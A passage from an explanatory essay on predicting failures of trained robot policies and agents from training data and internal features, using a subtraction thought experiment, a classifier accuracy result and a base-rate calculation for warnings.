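Ahmed and colleagues also used their features to raise an alarm while the robot works. For example, the alarm might go off when the policy is about to close the gripper but the feature for "gripper near bowl" is inactive. In simulated tests with π0.5, the alarm detected 99% of failures and went off in 3% of successful attempts. It typically went off 10 steps after the attempt started to go wrong. On a real robot, the main version was not clearly better than chance, partly because the operator stopped failing attempts after about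 two seconds. The alarm can stop a bad attempt, but training it requires recordings of the robot failing as well as succeeding.

### Two tasks with the same training run

Better measurements would help with some of these problems, but no measurement of training can show on its own whether an agent will fail, because the same demonstrations can be meant to teach different tasks. Suppose Alice and Ben record the same 20 subtractions, none of which needs borrowing. Alice wants to teach subtraction. Ben has a machine with three sliders, each marked from 0 to 9, and wants to know how far each has to move between two settings. For 685 and 243, both write 442. For 523 and 187, Alice wants 336 and Ben wants 464.

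If Ben and Alice train the same network with the same random seed, their runs match in every loss value, gradient and internal feature, and produce the same policy. If that policy is smaller-from-larger, it is perfect for Ben but wrong for Alice whenever a problem needs borrowing. A warning calculated from the training run would be the same for both, so it would be wrong for one of them. Similarly, in Li's model, the same trained rule can be harmless on one group of test data and fail on another.

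Garg and colleagues prove a related result for classifiers. The exact distribution of the training data and the frequency of each input in use are not enough to calculate an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in use. The calculation also requires assumptions that determine the correct answers for those inputs.

A common assumption is that every input in use also occurs in training, with the same correct answer. We can then calculate accuracy in use by reweighting the training examples. If a type of input makes up 1% of the training data and 10% of the inputs in use, each training example of that type counts ten times as much. But a training set of easy subtractions contains no borrowing, so reweighting it can't estimate accuracy on problems that require borrowing.

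Hardly anyone has Ben's task, however. Nearly everyone who demonstrates column subtraction wants subtraction, so if a signal revealed smaller-from-larger inside the network, a warning would almost always be correct. Telling a language model to "subtract" also gives it information that distinguishes the two tasks. The argument rules out a guarantee for every possible task, but a signal could still be useful for the tasks people usually teach.

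The usefulness of predicting failure from training measurements would depend on experience with similar tasks. A company that hosts thousands of recorded skills could gather that experience from users' later corrections, much as Monin labelled past runs. The predictions would be least reliable for unusual tasks, where there are few past cases to learn from.

Suppose that one agent in ten is missing a type its user cares about, and that a predictor is right 74% of the time whether or not a type is missing. An agent with a warning would then have a 24% chance of missing such a type, and an agent without one would have about a 4% chance. The warnings would be enough to decide which agents to test first, but the rest would still need testing, because among 1,000 agents, 26 of the 100 with a missing type would get no warning.
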